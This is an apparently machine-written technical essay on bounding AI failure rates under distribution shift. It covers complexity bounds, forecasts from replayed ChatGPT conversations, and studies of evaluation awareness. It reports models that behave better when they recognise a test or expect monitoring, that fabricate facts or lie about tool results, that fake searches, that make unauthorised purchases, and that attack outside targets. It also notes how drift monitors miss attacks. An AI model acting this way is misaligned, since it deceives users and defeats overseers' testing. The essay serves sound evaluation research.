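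The weighted complexity is more useful for sets too large to list. For the filter with an adjustable threshold, unsafe responses in low-resource languages now move the signed sum about three times as far as the others. Although the set of thresholds is infinite, its complexity is about 0.0005, twice its value under the evaluation shares. The weighted complexity is also useful in training, for estimating how much data from each population a search through a vast set of models will need.

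Later work has largely settled that last question. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that can request more data from any of K populations during training. The aim is a model whose loss on its worst population is within a margin e of the best achievable. The paper's algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to the populations on which the current model does badly and collects more data from them. If the set of models has VC dimension d, the algorithm needs on the order of (d + K)/e² examples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Sampling each population separately would take on the order of d × K/e². With d = 1,000 and 50 languages as the populations, d + K is 1,050 and d × K is 50,000.

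Two obstacles make this hard to use for a release. First, the algorithm outputs a random choice among many models, and in the hardest cases a learner who must settle on one fixed model from the set still needs d × K/e² examples. Second, a margin of 0.1 percentage points makes 1/e² a million, so with d = 1,000 the total would be on the order of a billion graded examples. The result is still consistent with the advice from nuclear engineering on where to collect data, which is to test more where a population might grow or the model might be weak.

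### Replacing a mixture with one of its populations

A learner may know the Rademacher complexity for one population but have data from a mixture. If the mixture is close to that population, the learner might treat the two as the same and add a small correction for the difference.

Let D be the population, Q the mixture, and γ the total variation distance between them. (This γ is a distance from 0 to 1 and has nothing to do with the multiplier in the hockey-stick divergence.) Let B(n) be the largest empirical complexity that any sample of n prompts can have. The tempting claim is

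Rad_n(Q) ≤ Rad_n(D) + 2γB(n),

where Rad_n(Q) is the expected complexity for n prompts from the mixture, and Rad_n(D) the same for n prompts from the population. The argument for it is short.

1. Both expected complexities average the same quantity, Rad_S(F), over possible samples S.
2. Their difference is at most the sum, over all samples, of Rad_S(F) times the absolute difference between the two probabilities of S.
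3. Rad_S(F) is at most B(n), and the absolute differences add up to 2γ.

Putting the claim into the ordinary uniform bound would give a bound for mixture data. With probability at least 1 − η, every candidate would satisfy

failure rate under Q ≤ measured rate + 2 × Rad_n(D) + 4γB(n) + √(ln(1/η)/(2n)).

It would also give a simple test of whether a mixture can be treated as a single population, namely whether the correction 2γB(n) is no larger than Rad_n(D). For linear regression with d coefficients, similar reasoning limits γ to about √(d/n), which is 0.07 with 100 coefficients and 20,000 data points.

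The third step is wrong. The absolute differences would add up to 2γ if S were a single prompt, but S is a sample of n prompts, and two distributions over samples can be much further apart than the distributions over single prompts that generate them. Someone who can barely tell from one prompt whether it came from D or Q may be nearly certain after seeing a thousand from the same source.

### A counterexample with four prompts

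Suppose a prompt drawn from the mixture falls in some region A with probability 0.1, and a prompt drawn from the population D never does. The two distributions are otherwise identical, so γ = 0.1. The set F contains one function, which is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

This example takes the absolute value of the signed sum before averaging, as Bartlett and Mendelson do, so that a single function can have a complexity above zero. Samples from D contain no prompts from A, so every signed sum is 0 and Rad_n(D) = 0. A sample of four prompts from the mixture can contain from zero to four prompts from A.

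| Prompts from region A | Probability | Average absolute value of the signed sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2916 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives 0.346. Dividing by the four prompts gives a complexity of 0.086. The largest complexity of any sample of four is 1.5/4 = 0.375, so the claimed limit is

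0 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.075.

The true complexity is higher, so the claim is false.

The complexity can also exceed the claimed limit when it is defined without the absolute value. If we add a second function that is always 0, corresponding to a candidate that never fails, the complexity is 0.043 and the claimed limit is 0.0375, each exactly half its earlier value.

The claimed limit is too low by a larger factor as γ falls, because for large samples the true complexity in this example is proportional to √γ and the claimed limit to 2γ. With 20,000 prompts and γ = 0.01, the complexity is 0.00056 and the claimed limit is 0.00011, about a fifth of that. In a uniform bound, which doubles the complexity, the shortfall is about 0.09 percentage points. This is small compared with the other terms, but a certificate still needs a valid inequality.

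### Three ways to repair it

The most direct repair is to use the distance between whole samples, which is at most 1 − (1 − γ)^n, the same formula as for a conversation of n turns. Since Rad_S(F) lies between 0 and B(n), the proof of the additive bound then gives

Rad_n(Q) ≤ Rad_n(D) + B(n) × [1 − (1 − γ)^n].

For four prompts the limit is 0.375 × 0.344 = 0.129, safely above the true 0.086.

The counterexample has the structure that makes samples differ most for a given total variation distance between single draws. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) uses the same structure, with one coin that lands heads with probability 1/n and another that never does. After n tosses of each coin, the distance between the distributions of the two sequences is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is more than 0.63 for every n.

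In more favourable cases the distance grows more slowly. But Kontorovich proves that samples of n prompts are at least about 0.18 × γ√n apart as long as γ√n is below 1. For γ = 0.001 and 20,000 prompts, the distance between samples is therefore at least 0.025, and it can be almost 1. When it is almost 1, the correction in the repaired bound is about B(n), which makes the bound useless because no complexity can exceed B(n). Keeping the correction below a tenth of B(n) with 20,000 prompts would require a γ of about 0.000005.

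The coupling can also work prompt by prompt. Pair each prompt from D with one from Q so that the two differ with probability γ. On average, a fraction γ of the n pairs differ, and replacing one prompt changes Rad_S(F) by at most 1/n if every function runs from 0 to 1. So

Rad_n(Q) ≤ Rad_n(D) + γ.

This is a valid bound, and with four prompts it gives 0.10, but the correction doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

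It is better to forget about γ and split the sample into its populations. Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Universum Prescription*, prove that the complexity of a pooled sample is at most the average of its parts' complexities, weighted by the number of prompts in each. The reason is that one function must serve for the whole pool, while each part may choose its own best function, and separate choices can only match the signs better. Zhang and colleagues prove the same inequality for any number of populations. Averaging over how many prompts the mixture happens to supply from each population gives

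Rad_n(Q) ≤ average of Σ_k (n_k/n) × Rad_{n_k}(D_k).

This limit is exact in the counterexample because the prompts outside region A contribute nothing. The table gives every limit for γ = 0.1 at three sample sizes.

| Limit on the complexity | 4 prompts | 100 prompts | 20,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True complexity | 0.086 | 0.025 | 0.0018 |
| One-prompt distance (false) | 0.075 | 0.016 | 0.0011 |
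| Distance between whole samples | 0.129 | 0.080 | 0.0056 |
| Prompt-by-prompt coupling | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Populations weighted by counts | 0.086 | 0.025 | 0.0018 |

The weighted version also shows when a mixture can be treated as a single population. For many sets of functions, a population's complexity falls in proportion to 1/√n_k. If the same constant applies to all the populations, the mixture's complexity is at most Σ √q_k times that of a single population with n prompts. That factor is 1.8 for the evaluation shares in the example release, and it cannot exceed 2 for any four populations. The mixture's complexity therefore falls at the same rate as a single population's, whatever the distance between the populations, including when they have no prompts in common.

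Zhang and LeCun needed a bound in the other direction. They trained image classifiers on labelled photographs mixed with unlabelled ones, which the classifier had to mark as "none of the above", and wanted to know whether low complexity on the mixture implied low complexity on the labelled part. They show that if at least half of the mixture is labelled, the labelled distribution's complexity is at most two to three times the mixture's, for samples of equal size. Their argument also uses no distance between the two kinds of photograph. They present it as a qualitative justification for their method.

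Constants like these matter a great deal in a certificate, even though they matter little in a theory about rates. Zhang and colleagues compare a sample with fixed numbers of prompts from each population to one drawn at random from the matching mixture. They prove that the fixed sample's complexity is at most 72 times the random sample's, which is enough for their theorem. Multiplying the example's complexity of 0.0011 by 72 would give about 0.08. A uniform bound doubles this term, so it would add 16 percentage points.

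An evaluator has little need for these repairs, because the company already holds a sample from Q and can compute its empirical complexity without knowing which populations the prompts came from or how far apart they are.

### Why δ remains in full

Even a perfect bound on a mixture's complexity in terms of γ would not help with a change of mixture, because γ compares a population with the mixture that contains it, while δ compares the test with deployment.

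The two distances, γ and δ, can take almost any pair of values. If the four populations in the example release have no prompts in common, English chat is at a distance of 0.40 from the evaluation mixture and speakers of low-resource languages are at 0.95, even if deployment matches the test exactly and δ = 0. Conversely, a test made up entirely of English chat has γ = 0, but δ could be 1 if the company released the model only to Yoruba speakers.

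When deployment consists of the test traffic plus something new, one could try to use γ in place of δ by treating the test distribution as the population P and the deployment distribution as the mixture. A bound on the complexity under P would then limit how far the failure rate in a sample of deployment prompts can be from the true deployment failure rate. The company cannot use this bound before release because it has no such sample.

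To get from the test sample to deployment, the company has to use two inequalities, one after the other. The uniform bound takes it from the measured rate to the failure rate under Q, and the additive bound takes it from there to P. With probability at least 1 − η, every candidate in F satisfies

failure rate under P ≤ measured rate + 2 × Rad_n(F) + √(ln(1/η)/(2n)) + δ.

The second inequality adds no chance of error, because δ depends only on P and Q and is the same for every candidate. For the same reason, nothing in the first inequality can reduce δ. Even for a single candidate, whose complexity is 0, the worst case adds the full δ.

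The table compares this combined bound with Mohri and colleagues' bound for the 200 candidates, using Massart's lemma without a cap on failures. It assumes the measured rates stay the same as the test grows.

| Test prompts | Uniform bound plus δ | Uniform bound on the reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15.7% | 6.5% |
| 200,000 | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| 2,000,000 | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Unlimited | 10.2% | 0.4% |

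With a hundred times as many prompts, the reweighted bound falls most of the way to the true deployment failure rate of 0.425%, while the bound in the other column never falls below 10.235%. Using exact binomial limits instead of Rademacher complexity lowers the top row to 1.0% for the reweighted bound and 10.4% for the other. A tighter estimate of sampling error therefore can't make up for not knowing which populations grew.

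When deployment includes prompts from outside the known populations, Mohri and colleagues add to the reweighted bound the summed absolute difference between the deployment distribution and the closest mixture in the chosen set. That sum is twice the total variation distance, so it is twice as large as necessary for failure rates. If 1% of deployment prompts are of a new kind, it adds two percentage points to the bound, though one would be enough.

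## What real deployments show about the assumptions

Every bound so far assumes that a model fails on a given prompt as often after release as it did in the test. But companies change the system around a model, and some models act differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI has published both its forecasts of failure rates and the rates it later measured in ChatGPT, and comparing them gives some idea of how much each problem matters.

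### Two sources of error

Let h′(x) be the deployment counterpart of h(x), the probability that the model fails on prompt x in testing. If R(P) is the failure rate users actually encounter, the change from testing to deployment splits exactly into two sums:

R(P) − R(Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] × h(x) + Σ P(x) × [h′(x) − h(x)].

The first sum is the prompt shift. It keeps the model's behaviour as it was in the test and changes only the prompts, so it is at most δ. The second sum is the change in behaviour on the deployment prompts, and no distance between P and Q limits it. Even if the deployment prompts matched the test exactly, making every distance 0 and every density ratio 1, a model that never failed in the test could still fail every time in deployment.

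Suppose the example release goes live with a different system prompt, and its failure rate for speakers of low-resource languages rises from 2.0% to 3.0%. The overall failure rate is then 0.575% instead of 0.425%, which is 0.34 percentage points above the 0.235% measured in the test. The shift in user prompts accounts for 0.19 points of that difference, and the change in the model's behaviour accounts for the other 0.15.

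The split, though not the total, depends on the order of the two steps. If we change the behaviour first, while low-resource languages still make up 5% of prompts, the behaviour change accounts for only 0.05 points and the prompt shift for 0.29. The order matters here because prompts in low-resource languages become more common and the model also now performs worse on them.

### Cues inside the prompt and changes outside it

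When a model recognises a test from something in the prompt, such as an exam-style question, the resulting difference in behaviour counts as prompt shift. The model responds to any given prompt in the same way, but the test and deployment contain different prompts. Suppose every test prompt contains a phrase that real users never write, and the model is safe only when the phrase is present. Then δ is 1 and the additive bound allows a failure rate of 100%, which is the model's actual failure rate in deployment.

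Reweighting would give no such warning, even though the phrase breaks its main assumption for all four populations. Even knowing the exact shares, the company would calculate an incorrect figure of 0.425%.

Many of these cues involve format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measures how well open models can tell tests from ordinary use on 5,733 prompts that vary format and context separately. The best model's AUC was only 0.622, and Llama 3.1-8B fell from 0.644 on an earlier set of chat prompts to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Evaluators can remove many format cues by rewriting their prompts or starting from real conversations.

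A company may also change things outside the user's message, by adding an output filter, connecting new tools, editing the system prompt or updating the model. If "prompt" means everything the model receives, a new system prompt counts as prompt shift, but δ is then 1 because no deployment prompt matches any test prompt. If "prompt" means only the user's message, δ can stay small, but the system prompt's effect counts as a behaviour change, which δ doesn't limit. Neither definition gives a useful bound, so the company has to test the model with the system prompt that users will get. An output filter or a model update is a behaviour change under both definitions, because it isn't part of the model's input.

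Such a change can be large. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports tests in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For unauthorised transactions alone, the rates were 38.0% and 7.4%. If a company tested with the policy and a customer then ran the model without it, the failure rate could more than double even if the tasks stayed the same. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall rates were much closer, at 3.4% and 3.0%, so the effect measured on one model doesn't reliably predict the effect on another.

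### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast deployment failure rates without using a bound. They replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model, as in the simulated deployments described earlier, and used the rate of bad replies as the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026.

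The most careful test was for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of failure, eleven for disallowed content (such as hate or help with violent crime) and nine mostly for misaligned behaviour (such as inventing facts or lying about the output of a tool). In their simulation, GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that users had held with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and another model graded the replies. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

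To check the forecasts, the researchers ran the same graders on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× too low |
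| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Almost exact |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× too low |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× too low |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× too low |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Exact |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× too high |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× too low |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecasts with production rates for all 60 combinations of category and release across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because the team analysed the other releases in retrospect.

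The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every release, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts, and simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this "no change" baseline, but the data did not support it. The forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score, which penalises large misses, was slightly worse (p = 0.66). One reason is that many rates barely changed between the two models. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer in eight. A company most needs to know about those categories before a release, but it can't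 tell in advance which ones they will be.

The forecasts compared more favorably with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. The forecasts of the rates themselves were more accurate than estimates based on difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this second result shouldn't count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

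The results for sexual content show how a pass rate can mislead. GPT-5.2 failed on 3.9% of the difficult prompts in this category, down from 6.6% for GPT-5.1, but its failure rate in production was higher, at 88.7 per 100,000 replies compared with 53.0 for GPT-5.1. Replaying conversations also gave the wrong prediction for this category.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

"Calculator hacking" means the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

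To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own deployment as well. This gives three rates for each category:

- the forecast, from GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations
- the replay rate, from GPT-5.4's replies to its own deployment's conversations
- the production rate.

The first two rates come from the same model in the same test environment, so they differ only because the prompts do. The second and third use prompts from the same deployment, so the gap between them comes from the environment. This is the same split into prompt shift and behaviour change as above, except that Williams and colleagues measured the errors as ratios:

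production rate ÷ forecast = (replay rate ÷ forecast) × (production rate ÷ replay rate).

With a perfect test environment, the largest error in any category would still have been about 2.5-fold. The prompt shift can explain at most that much of the 21-fold miss, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with a different system from the one that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this.

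The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so a nearly exact forecast, like the one for lying about tools, doesn't prove that both errors were small.

Failure rates varied from week to week even while the same model was deployed. The typical variation within one deployment was larger than the typical change between models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so the weekly figures reflect both prompt shift and changes in behaviour. A company that measures only one week with few failures could easily mistake that week's rate for the long-run rate.

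For a certificate, a forecast that is too low matters more than one that is too high. Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low. Multiplying every forecast by about 3.6 would have covered all the categories except calculator hacking, which needed a factor of 21. Nobody could have known either factor beforehand, and 20 categories from one release are too few to set a safety margin for the next one.

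### Older public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators collected the chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish them. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. Prompts that were two or three years old, and came from people who had agreed to publication, still predicted current failure rates fairly well.

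Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report fuller results for five models and 19 categories. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between WildChat rates and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. These estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to certify that a failure rate is below a given limit.

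The method's errors were about 37 times larger in six categories than in the rest. These six are tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, and include calculator hacking, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. WildChat contains few situations in which such failures can happen, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were a single greeting. Replaying more of these conversations doesn't show how the model handles prompts that never occur in them.

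Rankings of models held up better than rates. Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used a GPT-5.4 judge to check for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know why. The WildChat test may measure something that also affects how models behave in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures. In the second case, the agreement is weak evidence about the failures Petri was built to find.

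### Why real shifts were milder than the worst case

The additive bound would have been far too loose for these releases. Many of the tracked failures occurred between 1 and 100 times per 100,000 replies, and a total variation distance (δ) of only 0.001 allows 100 more. For extremism, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000, so the bound would be 101.3 at δ = 0.001 and about 5,001 at δ = 0.05. The production rate was 4.6, even with the error from the test environment included.

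Nobody measured δ between the two sets of conversations, but the exact formula from the section on total variation distance can illustrate a mild shift. The failure rate changes by δ × (a − b), where a is the failure rate on the prompts the shift adds and b is the rate on the prompts it removes. Suppose δ was 0.05 and a failure became 2.5 times as common, rising from 10 to 25 per 100,000. Then a − b is 0.003, so the model failed only 0.3 percentage points more often on the added prompts than on the removed ones, whereas the additive bound assumes a difference of 100 points.

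A plausible explanation is that most users change their prompts for reasons unrelated to the model's weaknesses, such as a new school term or an event in the news. Some of these changes bring in riskier prompts and others safer ones, so they partly offset each other. The GPT-5.2 conversations also ended less than six weeks before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began, and both models served the same product to many of the same people. A launch in a new country, or a new tool that attracts different users, could produce a much larger shift. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

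None of this evidence covers the rarest failures. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, seeing no failures in 200,000 replies is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 per 100,000, or 150 failures a day at ten million prompts a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time.

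A proposed improvement is to replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct for the uneven sampling. This would help with rare failures on familiar kinds of prompts, but not if a new model has abilities that no old conversation calls on.

The September 2026 simulation for GPT-6 Astra has the same limit. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees and graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without approval, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent, that result rules out severity-4 rates above about one in 18,000 for each model on this mixture of tasks. OpenAI adds that the results do not directly measure safety for outside customers,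 whose tasks differ from its employees' tasks.

Attackers are the other exception, because they look for prompts on which the model fails. Among people who send such prompts, a − b can be close to 1, as the additive bound assumes. They also try again after a refusal. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated for OpenAI's card that at least one of 15 attempts to plant malicious instructions in outside content would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The average failure rate in ordinary traffic is a very poor predictor of these rates.

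### When a model recognises a test

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have used steering, adding or removing a pattern in the model's internal activations while it runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, Anthropic suppressed several internal features, some related to fake or suspicious content. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn says that suppressing some of these features made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. We would expect this if the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

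In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem note that recognising a test may instead make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request, because it thinks the situation isn't real. They steered several reasoning models towards and away from awareness of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises their results as showing that the size and direction of the effect on safety varied from model to model. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a standard margin.

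Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test often has little effect on a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. OpenAI's simulation suggests the same. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra drew 53% fewer flags at severity 3 than Sol overall, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness. Awareness shown in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain why Astra looked safer.

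But these results depend on what a model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests showed no sign in the text that the model was aware of being tested. The strength of the internal signal on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

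Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled the models' reasoning until a detector found no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model 65 points more often. Discarding transcripts that mention a test may therefore leave the difference in behaviour in place, though the study doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers trained it in on purpose.

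Suppose a model has a measured failure rate of ε, recognises the test in a fraction w of the trials and behaves normally in the rest. If it never recognised the test, its failure rate on the same tasks could be as high as ε + w, because it might have failed every trial in which it had recognised the test. Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Even a perfect score at the maximum setting would be compatible with a failure rate of about 51% once the model no longer recognised the test. The real effect is probably much smaller, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given how often the model showed awareness of being tested and how little time there was for testing.

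Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions evaluations significantly more often than earlier models did.

A bad result in a test can be just as hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade it. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this influenced the model's actions. If the model attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the 60 runs overstate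 the danger. The institute also notes that in real incidents, other models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted outside their permitted scope.

A model's good behaviour may depend on whether it believes it is being monitored, even after release. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that awareness of tests affected how often OpenAI's o3 model misbehaved in evaluations. They worry about a model that behaves well mainly because it expects someone to check. Such a model could have a perfect pass rate in a test where every prompt suggests monitoring, but might misbehave for a customer whose settings suggest that nobody keeps logs.

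### A guardrail under two kinds of shift

A September 2026 experiment separated a change in shares from a change in outcomes. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that abstain unless they seem reliable enough to answer. Their system sorted requests by what the user wanted. They aimed for a certified precision of 90%, meaning that at least 90% of its answers were correct. A system can meet such a target by answering less often, so they also tracked coverage, the fraction of requests it answered.

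Priye and colleagues first changed the share of requests that were outside the topics the system could handle. The system had been calibrated on a mixture in which that share was about 6%. When it rose to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Recalibrating on data with the new shares raised precision to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. When they had to estimate the change from the requests instead of knowing it exactly, precision reached 86.7%, short of the target, with coverage of 68.7%. Recalibration worked only when the shares were known, which the reweighted estimate in the example release also requires.

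The next experiment kept the requests the same but turned some of the system's confident correct answers into errors. Because only the system's behaviour changed, every density ratio was 1 and reweighting had no effect. Only newly graded answers helped. With 5% of the confident correct answers turned into errors, recalibrating on new grades restored precision to 91.3% but cut coverage to about half. With 10%, the system could no longer certify any answers, so it abstained every time.

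Monitoring was too slow to solve the problem. When the change affected 2.5% of the confident correct answers, a monitor detected it within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Priye and colleagues created these errors artificially, and their classifiers are far simpler than a chatbot. The failure of reweighting doesn't depend on either fact, because a method that uses only prompts can't detect a change that leaves the prompts unchanged.

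### Users who adapt after release

A distance measured before release applies to the traffic at that time, but the release changes the traffic. OpenAI considers this a major concern for its replay method, because users adapt to what a new model can do. They give up on requests it handles badly, bring it harder work when it succeeds, and sometimes learn to get around its refusals. P therefore depends partly on the model.

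Suppose the company certified a failure rate below 0.5% for the example release, based on the expected rate of 0.425%. After the release, someone finds a phrasing that always produces an unsafe response. It starts as one prompt in 100,000 and doubles every week. After six weeks it makes up 0.064% of traffic, and the failure rate is about 0.49%. A week later the failure rate is about 0.55%, above the certified limit. This can happen even if the shares of the four populations stay the same, and δ has grown by little more than 0.001.

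The company would struggle to notice the increase. If it graded 2,000 random responses, it would expect between eight and nine failures before the phrasing spread and about eleven in the seventh week, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reading the failures would help more than counting them, since two or three would contain the same phrasing.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes the same problem for the filters that companies place around a model. These filters are calibrated on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the calibration data. That assumption can fail because attackers adapt, language drifts, and people mix languages in one message. A filter's accuracy can drop from 95% to 80% without any error signal, because human labels usually arrive days or weeks later, if at all.

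Leong tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares the filter's recent risk scores with a stored reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, after about 40 inputs on average. But these shifts were drastic, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and so far easier to detect than a phrasing that makes up one prompt in 800. The false alarm rate was 5.4 times higher on varied production traffic, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. The monitor could also miss an attack that gets past the filter, because the attack may not change the filter's scores at all.

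Grading a random sample of live responses requires neither the distance nor the assumption about behaviour, because the sample contains the prompts users now send and the replies they now get. The result applies only to the period sampled. In the example, a perfectly accurate measurement in the sixth week would have supported the certificate, but the failure rate was over the limit a week later.
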